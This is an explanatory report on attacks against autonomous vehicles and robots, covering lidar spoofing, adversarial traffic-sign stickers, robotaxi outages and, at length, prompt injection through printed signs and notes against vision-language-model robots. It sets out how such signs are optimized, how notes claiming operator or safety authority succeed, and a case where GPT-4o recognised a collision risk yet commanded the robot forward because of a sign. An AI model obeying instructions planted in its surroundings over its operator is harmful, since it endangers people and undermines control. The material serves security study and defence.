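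Flooding should be easier to notice because it leaves a distinctive random pattern, but repairing the data is much harder. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026) argues that the scattered points contain almost no information about the original scene, and proposes reconstructing it from the full record of the light the sensor received. Without this repair, the car can detect that its view of part of the road is missing, but not what is there. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues suggest slowing down, and say that how to choose a safe response is an open problem.

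*D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that compares the movement implied by lidar data with the movement measured by inertial sensors. The method detected spoofing of lidar-based localization and reduced the resulting drift in position. It protects the car's estimate of its own position, so it may not detect a phantom pedestrian, which can leave that estimate unchanged.

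Extra lidars may help less than expected. Because lidars interfere with one another, probably only one covers each part of the surroundings, so there may be no second reading to compare. An attacker could also aim a separate device at each sensor.

### Attacks that need no false pulse

Random timing and coded pulses don't stop a mirror attack, because the mirror returns the lidar's own light. The sensor calculates positions as if light travelled in a straight line, so it places a reflected object beyond the mirror. In the simplest arrangement, a car facing a mirror 20 metres ahead would detect its own reflection 40 metres ahead, approaching at twice the car's speed. In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) used outdoor tests and simulations to show that mirrors can add false objects and hide real ones.

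The attacker cannot control the approaching car's path or speed, so the phantom may appear in the wrong place or only briefly. *MirrorDrift* (2026), which used a moving mirror to disturb lidar-based localization, found that most of the benefit of careful placement disappeared when the car passed more than 3 metres away. Wind would also make it hard to keep a motorized mirror steady. *MirrorGuard* (2026) proposes a defence that removes phantoms created by roadside mirrors, and considers attackers who know the defence's full design and settings. This is a stricter standard than testing only against attacks designed without the defence in mind.

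In August 2026 researchers from Munich presented the Perspective-Shift attack, which works on both lidars and cameras. The attacker has to put a particular kind of tape over the sensor, as Laskov (2026) explains in *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches*. This requires physical access to each car, but both kinds of sensor are on the outside, where a passer-by can reach them. Because the tape stays on the car, the attacker doesn't have to aim at a moving target or remain nearby. An inspection before each trip could find the tape, as could a sensor that checks its own window for dirt.

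## Altered traffic signs in the laboratory and in cars on sale

If a car misreads a stop sign with stickers on it as "speed limit 45", the failure is in the AI model that interprets the camera's image. The camera has recorded the sign correctly, and most drivers would still recognize it as a stop sign. In 2017, researchers caused this error in their own models with a few printed stickers. Another group later tried similar attacks on four production cars, and nearly all the attacks failed.

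### How a small change misleads a model

A sign classifier is a neural network that takes the pixel values of an image and gives each type of sign a score. Training adjusts the network's weights in small steps that reduce its error on labelled photographs. An attacker can use the same mathematics to increase the error by adjusting the pixels while keeping the weights fixed. The result is an adversarial example, an input altered on purpose so that the model gets it wrong.

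The change can be small because many tiny effects add up. Suppose, as a simplification, that the score for "stop" is a weighted sum of the 3,072 colour values in an image 32 pixels square, and that every weight is 0.01 in size, some positive and some negative. If an attacker shifts each value by 0.02 in the harmful direction, the score falls by

3,072 × 0.01 × 0.02 ≈ 0.61.

Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out and typically changes the score by only about 0.01. A model can therefore pass every test with noisy images and still have this weakness.

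An attack on a real sign is harder than an attack on an image file. The camera may not register very faint changes, the printer cannot reproduce every colour, and the attacker cannot alter the background. The sign also looks different from every distance and angle. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, built these limits into the search. Their method looks for the change δ that minimizes

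λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS + average over i of J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), y*)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| δ | The change to the sign's colours |
| M | A mask that confines the change to chosen areas of the sign |
| ‖M·δ‖ | The size of the change |
| λ | How much weight the search gives to keeping the change small |
| NPS | A penalty for colours that a printer cannot reproduce |
| xᵢ | One of many images of the sign, taken under different conditions |
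| Tᵢ | The adjustment that makes the change fit image i, for example by rotating it with the sign |
| f | The classifier under attack |
| y* | The false answer the attacker wants |
| J | The gap between the classifier's answer and y* |

The last term adapts the attack to physical signs by averaging over photographs taken from different angles and distances and in different light, so a design that works only from straight ahead scores badly. The team used real photographs as well as computer-altered ones because simulated changes can miss physical effects. An attacker who doesn't care which wrong label the model outputs would instead maximize the gap between the model's output and the true label.

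### The stop signs of 2017

Eykholt and colleagues attacked two classifiers that they had built themselves, with full access to the weights of both. LISA-CNN recognized 17 common American signs with 91% accuracy. GTSRB-CNN was trained on the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), a standard set of photographs, with American stop signs substituted for the German ones. Its accuracy was 95.7%.

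The researchers photographed the altered signs from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees to the side. They then filmed some of the signs with a smartphone on a car that approached from about 250 feet at no more than 20 miles per hour, and tested every tenth frame. They counted an attack as a success only if the model classified the sign as the particular speed limit they had chosen.

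| Alteration to the stop sign | Model | Success from fixed positions | Success from the moving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster covering the whole sign | LISA-CNN | 100% | 100% |
| Abstract stickers | LISA-CNN | 100% | 84.8% |
| Stickers resembling graffiti | LISA-CNN | 66.7% | Not reported |
| Abstract stickers | GTSRB-CNN | 80% | 87.5% |

These results showed that an attack could survive changes of viewpoint, which was disputed at the time. They are weaker evidence about cars, because a person cropped each image around the sign before the model classified it. With partly random cropping, the success rate of the abstract stickers fell to 70% on LISA-CNN and 60% on GTSRB-CNN. The model's confidence was also sometimes low. In 4 of the 15 positions from which the abstract stickers fooled LISA-CNN, it gave the false speed limit less than 50% confidence. A system with a confidence threshold might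 have ignored those answers, but it would still have missed the stop sign.

The cropping matters because a car must find a sign in the whole scene before it can read it. A model that does both is called a detector. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) states the objection in its title. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) recounts that sceptics first doubted that attacks would survive realistic changes of view and, after Eykholt's team showed that they could, found that the stickers did not fool leading detectors. Eykholt and colleagues replied with an improved version that fooled a detector.

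The laboratory attacks did not involve a car's own software. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports the first successful attack on a commercial sign-recognition system, in real driving and without access to the system's internals. The result showed that production cars could be vulnerable, but it did not establish how many were.

### Four cars on sale

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested four production cars, drawn from a list of five models. They used three attacks that other researchers had published, each designed to hide a sign from the car.

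The attacks failed in 28 of the 30 combinations the team tested and worked reliably in the other two, an overall success rate of 6.67%. The average success rate in the original papers was 51.6%. Because the results varied so much between combinations, the overall rate is a poor guide to what would happen to any particular car. An attacker who can rent the same model and try several signs would look for a combination that works.

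The team drove at 5 miles per hour and made three runs for each combination. An attack that failed in all three runs could still have a true success rate as high as 63%, so a single combination proves little, but 28 such results together are strong evidence that the attacks rarely transferred to these cars. The low speed probably helped the cars read the signs. A car takes about 13 seconds to cover the last 30 metres to a sign at 5 miles per hour, but little more than 2 seconds at 30, so the camera had about six times as long to read the sign as it would on an ordinary street.

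### How remembering a sign changes the odds

Wang and colleagues identified a likely reason for the failures. Commercial systems commonly keep a sign in memory after recognizing it, even if they no longer detect it in later frames, which the researchers call spatial memorization. This is sensible fault tolerance, since a passing truck can block the camera's view of a sign the car still has to obey. It also makes a real sign difficult to hide, because the attack has to prevent recognition throughout the car's approach.

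Eykholt and colleagues had instead assumed that a car would classify a series of frames and take a majority vote. The choice of rule makes a large difference. The table assumes that an altered sign fools a model in 60% of frames and that each frame is independent. The second and third columns show how often the car misses a real sign under each rule. The last column applies the same 60% to a fake sign that the car should ignore.

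| Frames | Real sign missed if one correct frame is enough | Real sign missed if the car needs a majority | Fake sign accepted if one fooled frame is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 5 | 8% | 68% | 99% |
| 11 | 0.4% | 75% | Over 99.9% |
| 21 | 0.002% | 83% | Over 99.9% |

With 11 frames, the second column is 0.6 to the 11th power, because every frame has to be wrong. The third is the chance that at least 6 of the 11 are wrong. Majority voting is a standard way to suppress random errors, but here it makes a fairly good attack more successful, while memory almost eliminates it. When the attack uses a fake sign, memory helps the attack, because even an image that fools the model in only 10% of frames would get into memory 69% of the time over 11 frames.

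Real frames are not independent. Two frames a tenth of a second apart show nearly the same view in the same light, so if the model misreads one, it will probably misread the next. In the extreme case, all the frames agree and every figure in the table becomes 60%. Dependence therefore raises the chance of hiding a sign from a car with memory and lowers the chances in the other two columns. If 11 frames contain only as much variety as 3 independent ones, the figures are 22%, 65% and 94%, which is still a large difference between hiding a sign and faking one.

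If a car remembers the signs it recognizes, a single correct reading may be enough to defeat an attack. When Eykholt and colleagues tested the stickers on GTSRB-CNN, the model read the stop sign correctly from 2 of the 15 positions, with 75% and 90% confidence. The attack scored 80% in the laboratory, but a car that passed through either position might have recognized the sign and remembered it. The car also has to recognize the sign early enough to brake. At 60 kilometres an hour, recognizing it from 10 metres away would be too late.

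In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025), Ma, Wang and colleagues used an image-generating model to create pictures that resemble street art but that detectors classify as traffic signs. Of their 121 participants, 21% thought the pictures contained a real sign, compared with 90% for genuine signs. At night, one detector reported a stop sign in 47.8% of frames, and the team calculated that a system with memory would accept the false sign every time.

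The team then drove two production cars past printed versions ten times per scenario, on a sunny afternoon. The cars displayed the false sign, either a limit of 5 kilometres an hour or a warning about children crossing, in 97% of runs. To keep one run from influencing the next, the team drove the car away each time and made sure its memory was clear.

The contrast between 97% and 6.67% fits the explanation based on memory but doesn't prove it, because the cars and attacks were different, and Ma and colleagues were testing a method they had designed to transfer between models. They also judged success by what appeared on the dashboard. As with lidar spoofing, it matters how far the error travels through the vehicle. A driver can ignore a false speed limit on a display, but the error becomes dangerous if the car brakes by itself, which the team tested only in a simulator. There the car stopped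 for the false stop sign in all ten trials but never for the older fakes, which it recognized too late to affect its driving.

### Training models to resist attacks

Adversarial training is the most widely used defence. The developer alters images to fool the model, trains it on them with the correct labels, and repeats the process as the model improves. Curran, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Achieving the Safety and Security of the End-to-End AV Pipeline*, a position paper on self-driving security, say this makes models much more robust against known attacks but slightly less accurate in normal conditions. That trade-off may be hard to justify, because every car reads unaltered signs daily and few will ever encounter an altered one.

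A defence that works against one attack may fail against another. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé, 2026) compared nine common defences that do not use adversarial training, testing four types of model against shadows, reflected light and printed patches. Each defence made at least one case worse. Compressing the image, for example, raised one model's accuracy on printed patches by 8.7 percentage points but cut its accuracy on shadows by 11.8.

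The paper's own method, LAMDA, teaches the model to associate each sign with a written description, such as a red octagon, and discards the text after training. It improved results in every combination, by up to 13.2 points, and usually improved accuracy on unaltered signs too. In a test with a printed patch on a real sign, correct readings rose from 6 out of 16 to 12 out of 16, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. The larger comparison also used attacks prepared in advance against other models. A patch designed specifically for a model trained with LAMDA would probably be more effective.

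### Defences with a guarantee

A certified defence avoids this problem by proving that no patch up to a certain size can change the classifier's answer. PatchCleanser, for example, covers parts of the image with square masks. Their 36 possible positions overlap so that at least one mask will completely cover such a patch wherever the attacker puts it. An image can be certified only if the classifier reads the unaltered sign correctly under every mask and every pair of masks, 666 combinations in all.

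The proof depends on the mask that covers the patch. With that mask in place, the patch has no effect, and the classifier is known to classify the image correctly whichever second mask is added. If the classifier gives a wrong answer under some other mask, adding the mask that covers the patch will therefore change the answer. PatchCleanser accepts a minority answer only if it stays the same under every second mask, so it always returns the correct answer.

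In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) found that PatchCleanser could certify only 1.7% to 4.8% of 2,000 test images from GTSRB when the classifiers were trained normally. With the smaller of the two models, it certified none of the 651 speed-limit signs. A mask over the centre hides the digits, so 30, 50 and 80 look the same. Retraining the models on images covered by pairs of the same masks raised the certified share to between 53.5% and 60.0%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered signs by 0.6 to 2.4 percentage points.

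A dependability argument needs this kind of evidence, because it holds however clever the attacker is. The 60% is a lower bound, since an attack may still fail on an image without a certificate. But the guarantee covers only one square patch filling at most 2.4% of the image, which is about 12 centimetres wide on a 76-centimetre stop sign that fills the picture. The certificate would not cover the 2017 attack, which used several stickers. It would not stop a fake sign either, because the proof starts from an image of a real one. Checking up to 666 versions of each image may also take too long in a moving car.

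Programs that search images for suspicious patches can also stop a car from detecting genuine signs. Ma and colleagues tried three. The most cautious left 97% of genuine signs detectable, but 83% of the attacks still worked. The most aggressive reduced the attacks' success rate to 44%, but only because the car could then detect hardly any signs, including just 4% of genuine ones.

### Checking signs against a map

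A map is a more independent check because an attacker cannot change it with a sticker. *Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) explains that detailed maps for self-driving cars record the positions of signs. A car could then stop at a junction where the map shows a stop sign, even if its camera misses the sign, and could treat a reading of 5 kilometres an hour on a motorway as doubtful. Wang and colleagues found no evidence of this kind of cross-check in 12 of the 13 commercial car brands they examined.

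The map can't always overrule the camera, because road crews put up temporary signs that aren't on any map, and a car that ignored them would be dangerous even without an attack. The car therefore needs a rule for when the two disagree. The cautious rule is to obey whichever is stricter, but this lets a fake sign slow the car down. The car also has to know where it is, so spoofed satellite signals could make it check the wrong part of the map. Deng and colleagues add that attackers could falsify the traffic data that vehicles send in to keep the map current.

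### Warnings about cars or facts about models

Researchers disagree about what the laboratory results imply for cars on the road. *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, a review of 237 papers by Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, treats sticker attacks as evidence of a threat that persists across models and conditions. It argues that perception errors rarely stay isolated because the car's planning software acts on them with little human oversight. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) also presents altered signs as an easy way to deceive a vehicle. It lists newer variants, including a mirror that reflected sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign and made a classifier read it as 80, and patches that appear only in the light of headlamps.

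Curran and colleagues are more doubtful. They write that researchers rarely know whether an attack would make a vehicle do anything dangerous, and that studies define success too differently to be compared. Much recent work still has the same limits as the 2017 study. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) tested signs printed on A4 paper, and its sample photographs were taken from half a metre away. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) more realistically placed an infrared display in front of real signs at distances of 5 to 20 metres, but it too tested classifiers on their own rather than a car. MohajerAnsari and colleagues prepared their attacks on models called GTSRB-CNN and LISA-CNN, the same names as the two models Eykholt's team built.

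The laboratory work is good evidence that neural networks that read traffic signs are vulnerable to altered signs, and tests on production cars confirm that some commercial systems are too. But laboratory success rates are a poor guide to how often an attack on a given car would succeed. For attacks that hide a sign, they were about eight times too high for the cars that Wang and colleagues tested. For attacks that fake a sign, the success rate per frame can be too low, because the car's memory of detected signs turns occasional errors into lasting ones.

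Neither study of production cars establishes how altered signs would affect robotaxis, which may combine cameras with lidar and detailed maps and have no driver to overrule a false reading. Outside researchers usually see only what a car displays or does, but a manufacturer can record the model's output for every frame alongside the car's final decision. It could run the published attacks at normal speeds and measure how many errors the car's memory removes and how many it preserves.

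## Printed text that misdirects robots using vision-language models

Some newer robots and research cars choose their actions with a vision-language model, an AI model that takes images and text as input and outputs text or actions. Such a model can read a sign correctly and still fail by following an instruction it should have ignored, whereas a car that mistakes a sticker-covered stop sign for a speed limit sign has misread it. In 2025 researchers used a printed sign to make one of these models command a small robot car to move forward, even though the model had just identified a possible collision.

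### Why a robot reads signs

Engineers can write rules for the situations they expect, but roads and disaster zones also produce situations nobody planned for. A vision-language model has learned from a very wide range of pictures and text, so it may respond sensibly to a scene unlike any in a robot's own training data. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the main reason for putting such models into cars and drones. It mentions videos of self-driving cars struggling with flaggers, the workers who direct traffic around roadworks with signs and gestures.

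The model receives the operator's instruction as text and the camera's view as an image. It converts both into the same kind of internal representation, and a language model processes them together. Words on a wall therefore reach the language model alongside the operator's words, and nothing reliably marks which ones it should follow. An attacker can exploit this through prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material that a model is only supposed to read. Attacks on chatbots usually hide the instructions in a web page or an email. For robots, *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) distinguishes tampering with the task before it reaches the robot from placing text where the robot's camera will see it. The second method requires only a printed notice and no access to the robot's software or network.

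In dependability terms, the sign is an external malicious fault, and the vulnerability is the lack of separation between instructions and observations. Designers cannot simply remove this vulnerability, because a robot sometimes has to follow a sign over its operator's instructions. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (Chang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with three signs that all tell a driver to turn right. One leads around a roadblock, another is irrelevant to the car's route, and an attacker put up the third to send the car off a cliff. Because the words are identical, the robot can only use the surroundings to tell which sign to follow.

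### The CHAI experiments

Burbano and colleagues, from the University of California, Santa Cruz, and Johns Hopkins University, tested three tasks. In the first, a drone had to make an emergency landing on one of two roofs, one empty and one crowded. In the second, a drone searched for a particular police department's patrol car using CloudTrack, a research system that finds objects from a description. The third was a driving task using DriveLM, a research system in which a model answers a chain of questions about six camera images and then chooses an action. The team ran each task with two general-purpose models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller, openly available InternVL2.5 8B.

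The researchers assumed an attacker who could show the camera a sign, knew the model's instructions, and could test signs on the model beforehand. Obvious signs often failed. In one street scene, the model still waited for pedestrians when shown a one-word sign, but drove on when the same word appeared in different colours. The researchers therefore optimized wording and appearance together. A second language model proposed short phrases and adjusted them based on the results, and an optimization program then tried combinations of phrase and colour. It scored each candidate on several images because an attacker can't know exactly what the camera will see. When signs were tailored to single images of the landing task, the success rate reached 84% on those images but only 48% on new ones.

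The table shows how often each model gave the answer the attacker wanted. The first three rows use images left out of the search. The last two rows come from tests with a small robot car in a university hallway, with the signs printed on paper.

| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone chooses the crowded roof | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
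| Drone takes an ordinary car for the police car | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| DriveLM chooses the attacker's action | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Small car, sign on another vehicle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Small car, sign beside its path | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

In every row of the table, GPT-4o was more reliable than the other model without an attack but less reliable under attack. Burbano and colleagues attribute its greater vulnerability to its better reading of text. A company that compared the two models only in ordinary conditions would choose GPT-4o without knowing that it was easier to hijack.

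The figures in the press mostly agree with the paper. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026) and The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* both give 68.1% for the drone landing. The paper's main results give 72.75% on the images used in the search, though one later passage still gives 68.1%. The press figure of 81.8% for DriveLM matches the paper's result on the same kind of images.

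The Decoder also reports that the landing attack's success "jumped" to 92% in a closed-loop simulation, in which the drone's movements change what its camera captures next. The 92% is in the paper, but the unsafe roof in that simulation was covered in debris rather than people, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. The simulation shows that the drone could keep making the wrong choice as the height, angle and light changed. Without the sign, it landed on the safer roof every time.

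The driving results are weaker evidence. The image sets contained just over a hundred images in total, and the DriveLM test scored separate decisions about still photographs from real streets. A car that makes one bad decision might correct it a moment later. The attacker in the study also knew the model's instructions, which a manufacturer might keep secret. But the team limited the search to ten phrases to reduce computation, and they expect that a longer search would find more effective signs.

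### Correct perception and a dangerous action

In one of the hallway tests, GPT-4o described the other vehicle and the sign on it, and wrote that moving forward could cause a collision. It then generated a command to move forward anyway, on the grounds that the sign suggested this was safe. DriveLM also continued to identify pedestrians, vehicles and traffic signals when a sign led it to turn left across an occupied crossing.

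A monitor that compared the model's list of objects with lidar data would have found nothing wrong in either case, because the lists were accurate and the error first appeared in the plan. In lidar spoofing, by contrast, false information that creates a phantom vehicle or hides a pedestrian enters early, and data from a second sensor may contradict it. To catch a hijacked plan, a monitor has to compare the action with the scene, for example by checking whether the path crosses a person the model has just reported.

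The model's written reasoning could help reveal the attack. In *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) photographed a table with fruit, vegetables and three coloured baskets, and put a printed note beside the baskets. They asked three models to plan how a robot arm should sort the items. In 99.9% of the 1,105 successful attacks, the model's explanation referred to the note. An alarm triggered by any such reference would have caught nearly all of them. It would also go off whenever a robot properly followed a real sign, so it would be more useful at a sorting table than on a street.

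### Notes that claim authority

Samarakoon and colleagues tested 20 notes with three arrangements of the table and three versions of the operator's command. Notes that looked like ordinary labels never worked. Notes written as if they came from the system, the operator or a safety authority worked in 57% to 80% of trials on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, depending on the command.

The attack's overall success rate on Gemini was 41.2% when the operator spelled out the whole sorting rule, up from 21.3% for a simple command to put a fruit in the blue basket. The researchers suggest that an explicit rule gives the attacker something to rewrite.

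| | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Trials in which the model mentioned the note | 35% | 50% | 24% |
| Share of those in which it followed the note | 77% | 58% | 21% |

The second and third rows follow from the percentages in the paper, and they cast doubt on one of its conclusions. The researchers argue that Qwen resisted mainly because it paid less attention to the notes, and that it complied whenever it mentioned one. But they also report that Qwen explicitly rejected the note in 20.2% of the failed attacks, which implies that it rejected about four out of five of the notes it mentioned. Its resistance therefore came from both inattention and a greater tendency to reject the notes.

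The experiment is smaller than its 5,670 trials suggest, because the team ran each combination ten times with settings that make a model's answers nearly repeatable. The team tested each model on only 180 different attack cases. The models only wrote plans from photographs, and no robot arm carried them out.

### Models that output movements directly

A vision-language-action model directly produces the robot's movements instead of a plan for other software to carry out. Most attacks on these models use printed patterns related to the patches that make a classifier mislabel a sign, but here the attacker is trying to change what the robot does.

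Yang, Liu and colleagues (*Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, 2026) placed a ball with a specially computed surface pattern in a robot's view. In simulation and on real robots, the ball cut the average task success of two models, Pi0 and RDT, by 31.2% to 39.9%, and in complex scenes success fell almost to zero. Xu, Koh and colleagues (*Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, 2025) designed a patch without knowing the model's architecture or the type of robot arm. The patch substantially raised the failure rate in a standard simulation, and their defence recovered much of the loss. These attacks mainly harm availability, because they stop a robot from doing its job.

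An attack that makes the robot do a different task could be more dangerous. *TRAP* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that hands a person a knife instead of an apple because of the pattern on a tablecloth. The attack targets models that output intermediate reasoning before they move, such as a list of subtasks or a box around the object to pick up.

To test how much this reasoning matters, the team gave models the instruction for one task and the reasoning for another. One model, GraspVLA, normally completed 94.2% of its tasks. With mismatched inputs, it completed the task in the reasoning at the same rate and never completed the task in the instruction. In two other models, the instruction and the reasoning had roughly equal influence. Developers often promote written reasoning as a way to inspect a model's behavior, but in GraspVLA an attacker can also use it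 to override the user's instruction. The attack worked with a patch printed on paper, although its designers had full access to the models' weights, which attackers normally lack for commercial products.

Text can also do harm by delaying a robot's decision without changing it. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) examines text in a scene that makes a model reason for much longer than it needs to. A car at 50 kilometres an hour travels another 28 metres during a two-second delay, so even a correct answer may come too late to prevent a crash.

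### Research models and commercial vehicles

None of these experiments tested a car on sale or a robotaxi in service. TechRadar's *Road markers are a new target for hackers* notes that all the CHAI tests took place in simulations or controlled settings, and Ismail (2026), in *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked*, writes that the attack is not necessarily a danger to existing autonomous vehicles yet. The attack would matter most for a vehicle that lets a vision-language model choose its manoeuvres without a separate check. The study does not show, as Ismail also writes, that a sign could make the AI push through a car's redundant safety measures. The DriveLM test measured a model's choice of action, with no independent emergency brake to overrule it.

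Drones may be closer to the conditions in the study. Burbano and colleagues chose off-the-shelf models partly because some commercial drone controllers already let operators use them. They did not test models that companies had trained specifically for driving, and they left adversarial training for later work.

The models have also changed since then. Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *Repeat-After-Me*, used text in images to attack newer ones, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They targeted software assistants rather than robots, and the attacker tried to make the assistant send a harmful command to another program. Against the commercial models, earlier methods of writing instructions into an image succeeded at most 18% of the time, while a method that revised its wording after each failure succeeded at least 47% of the time. A new model's resistance to published signs is therefore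 weak evidence that it would resist an attacker who keeps trying.

### Removing text or judging it

The simplest defence is to cover all text in the image before the model receives it. When Samarakoon and colleagues did this, none of 5,400 attacks succeeded and the models sorted as well as before. But the sorting task required no reading, whereas a robot that fetches medicine has to read labels and a car has to read stop signs. Chang and colleagues measured this drawback in an image-editing task, where a filter blocked every useful warning along with every misleading instruction.

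Another option is to tell the model to ignore written instructions in the scene. In the sorting experiment, this cut the attacks' success rate from 29.4% to 0.3% on Gemini, but only from 27.0% to 6.7% on GPT-4o. The attacks that still worked on GPT-4o were concentrated in a few notes. With the most detailed command, it followed two of these notes every time, which accounted for about half of the remaining successes. The warning therefore offers little protection against an attacker who has found one of those notes.

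Samarakoon and colleagues also had the same model check each plan in a separate request, which reduced the rates to 4.1% on GPT-4o and 2.9% on Gemini. The checker received the same photograph, including the note, so the note could mislead both the planner and the checker. A different model or a check that doesn't receive the text would avoid this common-cause failure.

Chang and colleagues tried to make robots follow useful signs while rejecting harmful ones. Their system asks the model, in three separate requests, to list all the text and symbols in the scene, judge whether they are legitimate in context, and plan the action. Across seven models, misleading text succeeded in 2.46% of cases on average, and most models still followed more than 95% of the useful signs. In a demonstration with a real robot arm, the system followed a handwritten warning about wet paint and ignored similar-looking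 text in an artwork. An unprotected model ignored the warning and followed the text in the artwork.

The three requests take longer than one, which is a problem for a moving car. The judging step also has to rely on appearances, and a false "road closed" sign can look exactly like a real one. The image can't show who put the sign up. Authentication could, and UC Santa Cruz lists it among the defences the team plans to explore. Burbano and colleagues expect it to work in a home, where it is clear whose orders the robot should accept, but not on a public street, where a stranger may have a good reason to direct traffic.

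A cautious designer could let signs restrict a robot's actions but never authorize actions it would otherwise avoid. Under this rule, a drone would not treat a crowded roof as safe because of a sign. An attacker could still use false warnings to keep a robot standing still, an attack that *AuthGuard-R* (2026) describes as semantic denial of service. The rule would also cause trouble at roadworks, where a flagger may need to wave a car into the opposite lane.

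### A collision check and its limits

A collision check uses measured distances, for example from lidar or radar, to test whether the planned path is clear, and it can reject the plan if it is not. Wording on a sign cannot influence the check because it does not process text. It could have stopped the small car from driving into the other vehicle, and a real car from turning into people on a crossing. An attacker would then also have to fool the distance sensors, which takes different skills and equipment.

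A collision check detects only collisions. A drone can follow the wrong car along a safe path, and an arm can put fruit in the wrong basket without hitting anything. *AuthGuard-R* calls this "safety-compliant mission hijacking". The robot remains safe but is no longer reliable. To detect this, the system must check each action against a record of the original task that text in the scene cannot alter. Such a check is easy to write for an arm choosing among three coloured baskets, but much harder for a car, because the passenger has named only a destination and expects the car to obey legitimate signs along the way.

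## Robotaxis that stop in traffic through outages, pranks and blockades

A robotaxi, or driverless taxi, usually stops if it cannot work out how to continue. Engineers call this stopped state a minimal risk condition. Stopping is a good response to a failed sensor on a quiet street, but in the middle lane of a ring road it can cause a crash. A power cut in San Francisco and a system fault in Wuhan, China, have each stopped large numbers of robotaxis. People have also stopped them on purpose, in one case with traffic cones.

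### What a safe stop gives up

The minimal risk condition gives up availability to protect safety. Pulling over requires working sensors and a free space, while stopping in the lane requires little more than brakes. A car can therefore stop in its lane after almost any fault, but every driver behind then has to notice it in time.

Remote assistance is supposed to keep such stops short. If a car's software cannot determine what to do, for example whether to enter a junction, the car sends a request to a person in an operations centre. It stands still until that person answers, then drives on by itself. Because cars that are miles apart all depend on the same staff and network, remote assistance is also a possible source of common-cause failure.

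### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A substation fire cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, nearly a third of the city's total, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns crossing. A car sometimes also requests confirmation before going. Waymo had introduced this check as a precaution when its fleet was small, and the check had worked in smaller outages.

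This time the requests arrived faster than staff could answer them. The times below come from Smart Cities Dive, Waymo's (2026) filing to the state regulator, and the city's response, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:09 PM | The major outage begins |
| About 3 PM | The outage peaks, and Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
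| About 5 PM | Confirmation requests rise far above their usual level |
| 5:14 PM | An ambulance sets out, and a stopped Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes |
| 5:55 PM | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6 to 8 PM | The city receives the largest number of reports about stopped cars |

Waymo had 829 cars in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 PM. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that the company classed as needing outside help, for a total of at least 53 hours. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, which the city put at up to 64, someone had to move the car manually, though Waymo points out that some of those cars had parked out of the way.

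The cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Waymo says many of the 1,593 long stops had other causes, such as congestion. Even if all of them had happened at dark signals, the cars would have made more than three-quarters of the crossings without a long stop. The driving software did fairly well per junction, but a few dozen badly placed cars were enough to hold up the city's emergency services.

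SFMTA found 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 PM and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. At the burning substation, firefighters had to move a Waymo car to make room for other crews. Another car fully blocked a street near a second fire. One bus or tram waited 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers, who were already handling about 40% more calls than usual, made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders. The calls totaled 2 hours and 36 minutes, most of it on hold, and one staff member stayed on the line for 53 minutes.

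The city admits it cannot cleanly separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut, and it thinks its records miss many incidents because staff had more urgent work. Waymo's information was incomplete too. The company knew of two cars that first responders had moved, while the city documented at least four such incidents.

### When requests outrun the operators

A simple queue shows why a service can work well all afternoon and then fail within an hour. The load on the operators is

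load = requests per minute × minutes per request ÷ number of operators.

Waymo's filing gives no staffing figures, so the table assumes ten operators and an average of one minute per request. Together they can answer ten requests a minute. The table also assumes that requests arrive at random and that some take longer than others.

| Requests per minute | Load | Average wait for an operator |
|---|---|---|
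| 5 | 50% | Under 1 second |
| 8 | 80% | 12 seconds |
| 9 | 90% | 40 seconds |
| 9.5 | 95% | 1 minute 39 seconds |
| 9.9 | 99% | 9 minutes 38 seconds |
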